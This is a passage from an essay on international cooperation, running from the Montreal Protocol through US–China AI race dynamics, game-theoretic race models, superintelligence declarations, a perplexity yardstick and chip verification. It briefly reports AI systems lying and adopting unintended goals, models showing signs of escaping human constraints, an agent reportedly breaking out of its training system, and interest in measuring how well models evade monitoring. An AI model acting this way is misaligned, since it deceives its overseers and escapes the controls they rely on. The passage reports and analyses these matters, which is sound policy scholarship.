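Poorer countries objected that rich countries had caused most of the damage and now wanted everyone to buy more expensive chemicals. The Protocol gave developing countries an extra ten years to comply, but China and India did not join. In London in 1990, governments agreed to phase out CFCs completely and to set up a fund to cover poorer members' extra costs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

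By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined the Montreal Protocol, and countries have since phased out about 99 per cent of the chemicals it covers. Each country reports its own production and use, but anyone with the right instruments can check the total in the air. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues found that emissions of one CFC had been rising since about 2012, although reported production was close to zero. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities tightened enforcement, and emissions fell.

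### How trade restrictions create a tipping point

The economist Scott Barrett explained in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) why this treaty worked when many others achieve little. No world government can punish a country that breaks a treaty or refuses to join, so the treaty has to be self-enforcing. Members must be better off staying in than leaving, and the other members must want to carry out any punishment.

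Suppose each of ten identical countries can pay 4.5 to cut its emissions, and each cut is worth 1 in cleaner air to every country, including the one that makes it. If all ten cut, each pays 4.5 and gains 10, which leaves it 5.5 better off. They face a cooperation problem because each country gets back only 1 of the 4.5 it pays, so it does better by leaving the cuts to others.

A treaty without penalties can solve only part of the problem. With five members, each would gain 5 and pay 4.5. If one left, the other four would gain only 4 each from continuing, so they would stop, and the country that left would lose its net gain of 0.5. No member therefore leaves. But a sixth country would gain 5 without paying if it stayed outside and only 1.5 if it joined, so the treaty stops growing at half the world. Barrett showed in a 1994 paper that treaties of this kind tend to be small when there is a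 lot to gain from full cooperation.

Now suppose that trade with any one country is worth 1, so a country that trades with all nine others gets 9. Members refuse to trade with non-members. The table shows what a country gets, including trade, depending on how many of the other nine have joined.

| Others who have joined | Stays out, free trade | Joins, free trade | Stays out, restricted trade | Joins, restricted trade |
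|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 5.5 | 9 | −3.5 |
| 3 | 12 | 8.5 | 9 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 15 | 11.5 | 9 | 8.5 |
| 7 | 16 | 12.5 | 9 | 10.5 |
| 9 | 18 | 14.5 | 9 | 14.5 |

Under free trade, a country always does better by 3.5 if it stays out. With trade restrictions, it does better by staying out only if six or fewer others have joined. Once seven others have joined, joining is better, and each new member makes joining more attractive to the rest. The restrictions therefore give the countries a coordination problem like the hunters', with one equilibrium in which nobody joins and another in which everybody does.

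The first countries to join would lose heavily if no others followed. A treaty can protect them by taking effect only when enough countries have ratified it. If the threshold here is eight, a country that ratifies early loses nothing, because it neither cuts emissions nor restricts trade until eight countries have ratified. Once the treaty takes effect, every member gets at least 10.5, more than the 9 available outside. The Montreal Protocol had such a clause, which required ratification by at least eleven countries that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption.

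Trade restrictions hurt members too, so outsiders may doubt that members will impose them. The threat was believable for CFCs because it affected few products and because, without restrictions, factories could have moved to countries outside the treaty, undoing members' cuts and taking their business. The fund also gave outsiders a reason to join, by paying them if they did. In the example, a payment of slightly more than 3.5 would persuade an outsider to join even without trade restrictions.

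The ozone problem was easier for rich countries than the example suggests. Barrett reports American government estimates that the Protocol would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Even if no other country had cut CFCs, doing so would have brought the United States about $1.4 trillion. It therefore had reason to act whatever others did, and the treaty's achievement was to bring in countries with less to gain.

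Climate change is much closer to the ten-country example. Governments have shared the same facts for decades, through regular scientific assessments that they approve line by line. But fossil fuels are part of almost everything countries make, so cuts cost far more and a ban on trade with non-members would be ruinous. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 had no effective penalty for staying out, and the United States never ratified it. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015 countries choose their own targets, and the United States has left twice without any penalty under the treaty. Shared knowledge of the danger was evidently not enough when countries gained more by leaving the work to others.

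### Whether ideas shape interests

In his theory, Barrett takes what governments want as given. Constructivist scholars of international relations, including Tannenwald, reply that shared ideas help determine what governments want. American leaders saw battlefield nuclear weapons as useful in the 1950s, but decades later their successors saw much the same weapons as a liability.

In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink described how a norm, meaning a standard of proper behaviour, spreads between states. Committed individuals and organisations first persuade a few governments. Once roughly a third of states have accepted the norm, including some whose participation is essential, others follow quickly, mainly because they want to be respected members of international society. Eventually people stop questioning the norm. Finnemore and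 Sikkink's examples include women's right to vote and the campaign against landmines. About 60 states supported a landmine ban by May 1997, and 124 signed a treaty that December.

Barrett also predicts a tipping point, so a sudden rush of signatures doesn't show which theory is right. The order in which countries join is better evidence. If trade penalties matter most, countries that sell more to members should join earlier. If reputation matters most, countries should follow those they admire or want to resemble, even when they have little trade to lose. China and India joined the Montreal Protocol after winning the fund, which supports the explanation based on interests.

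The ozone treaty still shows that ideas can change interests, in a sense that Barrett could accept. Before 1974 nobody knew of a reason to limit CFCs. Molina and Rowland gave governments one by discovering that CFCs could destroy ozone, without changing how much anyone valued health or money. The nuclear taboo supports the constructivists more strongly, because people came to judge a weapon differently even though they already knew most of what it could do.

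Private records can help distinguish moral conviction from calculation. Tannenwald expects leaders who only weigh practical consequences to discuss escalation, targets and stockpiles, and leaders under a taboo to also say that using the bomb is simply wrong. She found both kinds of remark about Korea. But she adds that a very strong taboo may become an assumption that nobody mentions. If moral remarks and their absence both count as evidence of a taboo, the records cannot show that there wasn't one.

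A better test is how leaders act when the payoffs of using nuclear weapons change but the norm against using them stays the same. Precise, low-yield nuclear weapons could destroy some targets with far fewer civilian deaths than older bombs. If leaders have held back because of the damage and the outcry, we would expect them to become more willing to use these weapons against countries that cannot retaliate. If they consider every nuclear weapon forbidden, we would expect them not to use the smaller ones either.

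## The belief in an AI race between the United States and China

Expectations helped keep governments from using nuclear weapons, but they can also lead people to an outcome that nobody wants. A depositor who thinks everyone else is about to withdraw their money should try to withdraw first, and if enough depositors think so, a sound bank will fail. The sociologist Robert Merton called this a self-fulfilling prophecy. If the American and Chinese governments each believe the other is racing to build the most powerful AI, each has a reason to race, whether or not the belief was true at first.

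### Harari's paradox of trust

Harari says he encounters this belief among the people who build AI. At Keio University in Tokyo on 16 March 2025, he described two questions he asks people at companies such as OpenAI, Microsoft, Tencent and Baidu, according to Keio University X Dignity Center's *Special Talk Event with Prof. Yuval Noah Harari*. He repeated this account in Beijing eight days later, in the talk *AI and the Paradox of Trust*.

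Harari first asks AI developers why they are moving so fast when the risks are so great. Almost all answer that they would rather be careful, but if they slowed down, their competitors would not, and the most ruthless people would dominate the world. He then asks whether they could trust the superintelligent AI they are developing, meaning AI far more capable than any human. They say they could, although they have just told him they cannot trust their human rivals.

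Harari thinks they have this backwards. People have thousands of years of experience with one another and have learned ways to keep the pursuit of power in check. They have almost no experience with AI, and even early systems can lie and adopt goals that their developers did not foresee. Developers can try to design a safe system, but Harari counts a machine as an AI only if it can learn and change by itself. He concludes that people should build more trust in one another before they build superintelligence.

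The two answers are compatible, though they sound odd together. A developer trains its own AI and can test it before release, but it cannot control what a rival company does. A developer could also race without trusting AI at all, because if competitors are going to build a dangerous system anyway, holding back may seem to achieve nothing except losing. The first answer is therefore enough to explain the race, and only that answer depends on a belief about other people.

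Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, used to warn that China could overtake the United States if it built powerful AI first. But in September 2026 he wrote that companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models, and that democracies should coordinate with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible". That qualification concedes that those governments may not cooperate, so the worry about China overtaking the United States remains. The historian Niall Ferguson, who quotes Amodei in *AIpocalypse Now* (2026), calls slowing down a "nonrational decision" and takes the sudden agreement about it as a bad sign.

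In a conversation in London on 5 October 2026, Harari called the race to superintelligence "ideological, almost religious" (The Nerve, *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI*, 2026). He was contrasting it with the use of existing AI in medicine and transport, which he supports, and was not talking about the United States and China in particular. If the race does resemble a religion, people could stop it by ceasing to believe in it, but a change of story would not be enough if the competition would exist whatever anyone believed.

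### The case that the race is partly a story

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, warned that talking about an AI race, as well as being in one, could lead developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely. They acknowledged that the talk had some basis, since companies were already competing for a small number of talented researchers and China had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI.

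Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh later took a harder line in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* against the idea that the United States and China are racing for an advantage so great that the loser could never catch up. He calls this idea a "dangerous fiction", partly because it could bring about the race it describes. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a similar argument that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that the real race to match human abilities is mainly between American companies.

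Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* points out that China's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive plan for the technology, never mentions superintelligence or artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The plan aims to spread AI through the economy. The five-year plan that China released in March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. The government also hasn't gathered the country's computing power in one place, as a serious state project to build AGI would require. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also conclude that China does not yet appear intent on racing to superintelligence.

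Another argument is that Americans who warn of a race often gain from doing so. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his organisation needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded this was a sales pitch. In 2024 opponents of a Californian bill that would have required companies to safety-test powerful models claimed it would let China take the lead. These examples show why companies would repeat the story, but a company can also profit from a true warning. The reporter of the Transformer article co-wrote the paper behind it with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, so the article does not independently confirm his view.

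The belief can fulfil itself only if talk of a race in one country changes what people do in the other. In July 2025 the Trump administration published an AI plan whose first line announced a race for "global dominance". Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a conference in Shanghai said this made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is a single second-hand remark, but it describes the kind of influence between countries that the argument requires. In the United States, conservatives attacked Senator Bernie Sanders for discussing international cooperation on a panel with two Chinese scientists.

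The story also brings people together. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a Republican and a Democratic senator who agreed at the same hearing that America had to beat China, when their parties agreed on little else. Harari's theory would predict this agreement, but the same story makes it harder for Americans to work with people in China.

The Manhattan Project is a precedent for racing against a rival that was hardly competing. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a similar programme to build AGI. The Manhattan Project began largely because physicists feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb, but by the end of 1944 Allied investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near having one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project, but the work continued, and in 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own bomb. The mistaken belief about Germany thus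 helped to start a nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union.

### The case that the competition is real

The political scientist Allan Dafoe, who works on AI safety and governance at Google DeepMind, thinks that military and economic competition explains much of the history of technology. Societies can refuse an invention, but those that adopt a powerful one tend to outcompete those that don't. Japan's rulers had limited new technology for centuries when American steam warships sailed into Tokyo Bay in 1853. The Japanese could not match the ships and had to open the country to trade. Within fifteen years, responding to a real military threat rather than a shared fiction, they had overthrown the old government and begun a desperate effort to catch up.

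On this view, a government that decided the AI race was a myth would still face rivals with better weapons, hackers and factories. This would matter even if neither side believed in superintelligence. Dafoe thinks people can still influence who develops a technology first and what they use it for. But he warns that competition can counteract any attempt to resist it, and says reformers should focus on changes that will last.

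According to Chatham House, a London think tank, some obstacles to an agreement would remain even if everyone stopped talking about a race. The United States is home to many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them whenever it likes, so it has no incentive to bind itself by treaty. China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential models and training methods. The companies resist costly rules and know much more about their systems than regulators do. Chatham House therefore thinks lasting rules may come only after a crisis.

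Chinese writers, as well as Western ones, describe a contest over AI. Zhou (2026), in *From Technological Change to Global Governance*, writes that every major country sees AI as a way to take the lead in future development, and that governments and companies are investing heavily and competing fiercely. He notes with satisfaction that a Chinese model, Kimi K3, came fourth in an independent comparison of 189 models, and that the gap with the United States is narrowing.

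China's published plans are not conclusive either. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* points out that policy debates in Beijing are opaque, so scholars have to infer the government's intentions from its public statements, which would not mention a secret programme. Chinese companies may also be changing faster than official plans. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a researcher's survey of Chinese opinion, reports that the AI company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". The survey gives the impression that Chinese companies increasingly believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence.

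Dafoe and Chatham House make a convincing case that the two countries are competing, but companies and countries can compete for decades without anyone winning permanently. In the stronger version of the race story, whoever builds superintelligence first will dominate everyone else. Rendall and colleagues report that experts disagree about this. Some fear that superintelligence could find an enemy's submarines or stop its missiles, which would make its nuclear weapons useless. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures would defeat such attempts, and others expect spies to erase any lead. Nobody has the evidence to settle the question, but governments still have to act on some belief about it.

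Real competition does not rule out an agreement, either. DuPont and its European rivals were competing for customers when governments agreed to phase out CFCs, and the treaty changed which products would be profitable. Chatham House may also be too sure about what China cannot accept. The Soviet Union refused for decades to let foreign inspectors into its military sites, but in 1987 it agreed to admit them.

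### A race that could end in disaster

A small change to the traders' first table shows how beliefs about the danger of AI combine with beliefs about a rival. Cooperating now means restraint, and defecting means racing. Each country gets 4 if both show restraint and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Suppose that any racing, by one country or both, causes a disaster with probability *d*, and that the disaster costs each country 10.

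If the rival holds back, a country gets 4 by holding back too and 5 − 10*d* by racing, so holding back is better if *d* is more than 0.1. If the rival races, the country gets 2 − 10*d* by racing and −10*d* by holding back. Racing is then better by 2 however large *d* is, because the country faces the same danger either way.

Let *p* be the probability that the rival will hold back. On average, restraint is worth 4*p* − 10*d*(1 − *p*), and racing is worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*) − 10*d*. Restraint is at least as good when

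*p*(1 + 10*d*) ≥ 2, which rearranges to *p* ≥ 2/(1 + 10*d*).

| Chance of disaster (*d*) | A country that races alone gets | Each gets if both race | Restraint pays if the rival's chance of restraint is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.5 | 1.5 | Restraint never pays |
| 0.1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| 0.3 | 2 | −1 | 1/2 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −3 | 1/3 |

If the danger is below 0.1, each country does better by racing whatever the other does, so they face a cooperation problem. Above 0.1, they face a coordination problem like the hunters', and at 0.2 each needs the same 2/3 confidence in the other that the hunters need. Harari's advice to build trust therefore helps only if both governments see a serious danger. If they think the danger is small, trust only makes each more confident that it can race alone and get a payoff of 4.5.

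Each government acts on its own estimates, which can be wrong. Suppose both put *d* at 0.3, but each thinks the other puts it at 0.05. Each then expects its rival to race no matter what, so both race and get −1 when they could have had 4. Their only mistake may be about each other's estimates. Each government therefore needs to know that the other is worried, as well as being worried itself.

A false belief can also help. If the true value of *d* is 0.05 but both governments believe it is 0.3 and each expects the other to hold back, both will hold back and get 4 instead of 1.5. This supports the strong claim in the same way as the example of the god who fines cheats. It also has a similar weakness, since the restraint could end as soon as one government made a better estimate. It is not clear which kind of error is more likely. Rendall and colleagues quote a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who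 found it hard to be very confident either that power-seeking AI is a large threat to humanity's survival or that it is no threat at all.

The race story can also change how much leaders think winning is worth. Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" If leaders think that racing alone is worth 9 instead of 5, restraint can be the better choice only if *d* is above 0.5. A government that saw a one-in-three chance of disaster and trusted its rival completely could then still choose to race.

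The numbers are invented, and the example assumes that each country chooses once, without seeing the other's choice. It treats each country as a single player, although American companies are also racing one another. It also assumes that a second racer adds no danger. If each racer had a separate 0.3 chance of causing disaster, the chance of disaster with two racers would be 0.51. A country facing a racing rival would then get −3.1 by racing and −3 by holding back, so holding back would be slightly better whatever the rival did. The better choice therefore depends largely on whether one country's restraint makes the world safer while the other keeps racing.

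Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) built a fuller model in *Racing to the Precipice*. In their model, every team races, and each chooses how careful to be, from 0 to 1. Care slows a team down, and the team with the highest skill minus care wins. The winner's care is the probability of avoiding disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* is the enmity between the teams.

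Suppose two teams know that one leads in skill by *L*. If the leader takes care *s*, the other team can overtake it only by cutting its own care to just below *s* − *L*, which is then its chance of winning safely. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity between the teams. It will let the leader win if *s*(1 − *e*) is at least *s* − *L*, so the leader can raise its care to *L*/*e* without being overtaken. With a lead of 0.2 and complete enmity (*e* = 1), the leader must limit its care to 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. If *e* is 0.4, the chance falls to 50 per cent, and if *e* is 0.2 or less, the leader can be as careful as possible. A story that makes a rival's victory seem intolerable therefore makes the race more dangerous, even if nobody's skill changes.

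Armstrong and his colleagues also found that the danger can grow when teams know more about one another's capabilities, because a team that sees a close rival has a reason to take less care. This is consistent with the simpler example, in which knowing the rival's intentions makes restraint possible. Governments may find it hard to learn either a rival's capabilities or its intentions. Rendall and colleagues note that governments cannot count AI as they count planes or missiles, and that tests of what it can do are often unreliable.

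### What the two governments say and do

Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI at a summit in Washington in September 2026. On 24 September Trump said he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is" and that China did too, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Xi meanwhile urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported. The two leaders did agree to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

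Two days later Trump said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". He compared warnings about AI to climate change and other things he considers hoaxes, and he rejected cooperation with China. Al Jazeera's *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) quotes his explanation that "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other". A lead is a reason not to share technology but a poor reason not to slow down, because in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model the team with a large lead is best placed to be careful.

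Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, at the gathering where they and Putin issued their declaration on nuclear war. Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). But the next day, Trump said that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails", and said of superintelligence that "it may be too super". jacquesthibs notes that China's record of the meeting is short and adds little detail.

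The clearest commitment concerns weapons. In Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says the leaders want a human involved in any military decision that AI makes. He also says, more narrowly, that no "major military operation" should begin without one. Many uses of AI in war fit the first description but not the second. Bessent adds that the agreement had nothing to do with the competition over AI, and it does not require either country to build less powerful systems.

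The vocabulary is unsettled too. The White House said that the leaders had agreed to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and Bessent uses the new term for AI in general. China's foreign ministry said that it respected Trump's choice of words, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). Most researchers use "superintelligence" to mean something that does not exist yet. If the two governments use the word for existing AI as well, they cannot easily agree on what to limit.

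The two countries' actions look more like a race. The United States tightened its limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China shortly before the Shenzhen meeting, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent said American companies had to keep their lead as a defence against Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. He also said China was ordering few of the second-tier chips it could still buy because it was trying to build its own. Each country can see the other's chip policy as proof that the other is racing.

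Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published Qing Yuan's *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance* (2026). Qing Yuan writes that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints. The essay warns that in an "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid improvement, AI might develop goals that people did not intend and could even threaten human survival. It argues that no country can manage such risks alone. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, called this the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative an outlet.

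The essay may express the journal's view rather than a new policy, and it does not call for slower development. Qing Yuan also accuses certain countries, evidently the United States above all, of treating AI as a matter of national security, repeatedly imposing export controls and forming exclusive clubs. He says this has caused a loss of trust that has held up work on military AI and joint risk assessment. Even so, an authoritative Chinese journal has now published a warning about the danger, which gives Americans some reason to think that Chinese leaders take it seriously. Trump's talk of hoaxes gave Beijing the opposite impression of American leaders. In the worked example, a government that puts *d* near zero will race whatever its rival does, so if the rival believes that the government puts *d* that low, it has no reason to hold back.

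Qing Yuan recommends building trust first on less sensitive subjects. Qiushi's *Working Together to Build a Fair and Reasonable Global AI Governance System* (2026), which reissues the last part of the essay, lists climate warnings, public health monitoring and disaster relief. Such projects would give officials practice in working together. But neither government would gain much by cheating on a flood-warning agreement, so keeping one would reveal little about whether either would hold back a more powerful model.

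## Proposals for international limits on AI

Several recent proposals would limit the most powerful AI models. Some are public declarations that ask governments to act but don't bind anyone. OpenAI has suggested a common measure of progress that companies could use to set shared limits, and researchers have designed treaties under which inspectors would check chips and data centres. Each proposal depends on what people believe others will do, and the proposals differ on what happens if somebody cheats.

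### What a declaration can do

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published its Statement on Superintelligence. The statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until most scientists agree that it can be built safely and controlled, and the public strongly supports building it. More than 700 people had signed by the launch, according to AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025). They included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon. The Center for AI Safety later put the number at over 50,000.

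A month earlier, two other non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, had launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. It urges governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do and what nobody may use it for. Harari, one of its 300 or more prominent signatories, writes there that people have sometimes learned about the dangers of a technology the hard way, and may not get the chance to learn from their mistakes with AI. The organisers leave the choice of red lines to scientists and diplomats, but give examples, including letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons and building systems that copy or greatly improve themselves without human authorisation.

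Neither text binds anyone, but a public statement can still change what people expect of one another. In the race between two countries, both could fear disaster and still race because each thought the other was unworried. AI companies are in a similar position. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (July 2026) reported that the people building AI increasingly thought a slowdown might be necessary, but that no company could risk slowing down alone.

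That month, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called Pacing the Frontier (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the American government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". SmarterX, a company that publishes AI news, lists Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, among the signatories. Each could already have guessed that the other was worried, but now each can see the other's name and knows that the other has seen his, which makes the worry close to common knowledge.

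A company learns more from a rival's signature if an unworried rival would be unlikely to sign. Suppose the company thinks there is an even chance that its rival is worried enough to hold back, and that a worried rival would sign with probability 0.9. If an unworried rival would sign with probability 0.6, because signing is easy and looks good, a signature raises the chance that the rival is worried only to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6), or 0.6. If signing is demanding enough that an unworried rival would sign with probability 0.1, a signature raises the chance to 0.9. In the earlier example with a 0.2 chance of disaster, restraint was worthwhile only if the rival was at least 2/3 likely to hold back, so the easy signature would not be enough to justify restraint, but the demanding one would.

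Signing seems to commit a company to fairly little. Zhipu, the Chinese company that wants its next model to be "fully self-training", signed the call for red lines under its international name, Z.ai. Its plan breaks no promise, because the organisers do not ask signatories to accept particular red lines, and the example they give would allow self-improvement that people had authorised. But a competitor can infer very little from the signature about what Zhipu will build.

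The Statement on Superintelligence has a different strength, which is its support across party lines. The Future of Life Institute points out that both Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, signed it. Because people on both sides make the same claim, it doesn't signal loyalty to either, and a politician can repeat it without seeming disloyal. However, most of the famous signatories do not decide what AI companies build, so they have no AI development of their own to restrain.

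The red lines campaign has had little effect on governments. It reports holding six workshops in five countries and contacting diplomats from more than twenty. The same dangers came up at every workshop, including help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. This overlap is useful because governments have to agree on what counts as a violation before they can forbid it. But the campaign reports only meetings and supportive remarks, not treaty negotiations. Its deadline is 31 December 2026, and in mid-November Trump was still opposing global rules.

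### Perplexity as a common yardstick

A ban on superintelligence needs a way to tell how close a model is to the limit. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued on 22 November that companies should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and use it to inform shared safety standards. Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, based a proposal on this idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.

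Altman and Brockman want AI companies to agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the limits could loosen as safety methods improve, but a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do.

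A language model learns first by predicting the next token, or piece of text, in an enormous collection of writing. Researchers call this stage pretraining. To score the model, they give it *n* tokens of new text and record the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, … *p*ₙ that it gave to the tokens that really came next. Then:

loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*n*

perplexity = *e*^loss

A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, the same as guessing among four equally likely options. If the probability is 1/2, the perplexity is 2. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so the limit would be a minimum perplexity agreed on by companies.

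The yardstick is partly a convention, like the choice of what to use as money. Companies split text into tokens differently, which changes the perplexity score. Suppose two models predict a 100-character passage equally well, with 80 bits of uncertainty in all. If one splits the passage into 20 tokens, it has 4 bits per token and a perplexity of 2⁴, or 16. If the other splits it into 25 tokens, it has 3.2 bits per token and a perplexity of about 9. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, gives this as one of two obvious problems with the measure. Companies could solve it by scoring uncertainty per character on the same text. Which text they chose would matter less than whether everyone used it and nobody had trained on it.

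Agreeing on a measure is not enough to make it useful for limiting AI. Shopkeepers make a banknote valuable by accepting it, but companies can't make a model safe by agreeing that its perplexity is high enough. The perplexity score also has to track what models can do, and Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks it often does not.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed Pachocki's idea on 4 December but objected that perplexity does not account for reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. In this stage, companies reward a model for solving problems, writing working code and behaving well. *Anthropic Responds to the AI Speed Limit Proposal* (ifeng, 2026) gives the scores Kaplan used, and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) adds the comparison between GPT-4o and o3.

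| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Overall capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | About the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had similar perplexity. A limit just below GPT-4's perplexity would therefore have allowed most of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025. Such a limit would have more effect now, because OpenAI's pretraining improved greatly in 2026.

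In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov used 19 models that anyone can download to estimate how much a limit might slow progress. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on a broad index of capabilities rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52 per cent (95 per cent interval 35 to 75) of the 13.3 points a year gained by the best downloadable models overall. If this held for the leading companies, a limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold, because companies that could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else. Halving the speed would still give people twice as long to prepare for each new level of ability.

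Kaplan's second objection is that companies could cheat by making the score worse without making the model weaker. For example, a company could train its model to put half its probability on a symbol that never appears in text. Every correct token would then get half its former probability, and the perplexity would double, say from 4 to 8. When customers used the model, the company could discard the symbol and recover the original predictions. An inspector who examined the model would notice this simple trick, but Kaplan thinks ordinary-looking changes to training could raise the score with almost no downside.

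He also fears that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to give models unintended goals. Anthropic uses thousands of environments for reinforcement learning, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Besides loss, Kaplan would track how capable the finished model is, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

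Pachocki had already proposed using perplexity together with other measures, so the disagreement is narrower than it looks. Using more measures would make cheating harder, but it would also make agreement harder, since each company has a reason to prefer the measure by which its rivals would reach the limit first. A measure doesn't have to be exact. New START's rule for counting bombers was inexact, but each government could see the other's bombers, whereas nobody outside an AI company can yet check the perplexity of its models.

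Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen if one didn't. The companies have shown some signs of good faith. OpenAI says it paused work on its strongest models in September because an AI agent had broken out of its closed training system, and that the pause put the company at a competitive disadvantage. Pachocki admits that publishing OpenAI's scores showed its rivals where it stands, and Kaplan then published Anthropic's in return. But these are two companies in one country, and OpenAI expects models from around the world to approach today's frontier.

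### Checking chips, data centres and training runs

A rival government would want better evidence than a company's own figures. Most proposed treaties start with chips, because training a powerful model takes thousands of advanced chips, which very few companies can make. The United States and China could lead a group of countries that capped the computation used in any one training run, registered large collections of AI chips and let inspectors check how their owners used them. The countries could also ban research that led towards superintelligence or made cheating harder to detect.

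Engineers count computation in floating-point operations, or FLOP. The H100, a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022, does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second in training, or 3.5 × 10¹⁹ per day. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP, around half of what outside researchers estimate that GPT-4 needed, would therefore take about 2,900 of these chips 100 days. But as methods improve, companies need less computation to reach the same ability. If the amount falls by two-thirds each year, then after three years a company could reach that ability in 100 days with just over 100 chips. Governments would have to keep lowering the cap, and compliance would be harder to check each time.

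Satellites can already find the largest data centres by their buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, but they cannot show what the chips inside are computing and could easily miss 2,900 chips in an ordinary warehouse. Sales records have gaps too. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024. Even the lowest figure would be enough for the run in the example.

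*What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), by Yonadav Shavit, proposes a way to check how registered data centres are used. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of part of the model it was training. The developer would log the data and settings behind every run and give inspectors a digital fingerprint of the log, so that any later change could be detected. Inspectors would then pick snapshots at random and ask the developer to show which run each came from. They could repeat a short stretch of that run to confirm that the log was genuine.

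Suppose a company secretly uses a fraction *f* of its registered chips for a forbidden run, and inspectors check *k* registered chips at random. The inspectors will find at least one chip used for the run with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*. If *f* is 2 per cent, 150 checks give them a 95 per cent chance of finding one. These checks cannot detect a run that uses only unregistered chips.

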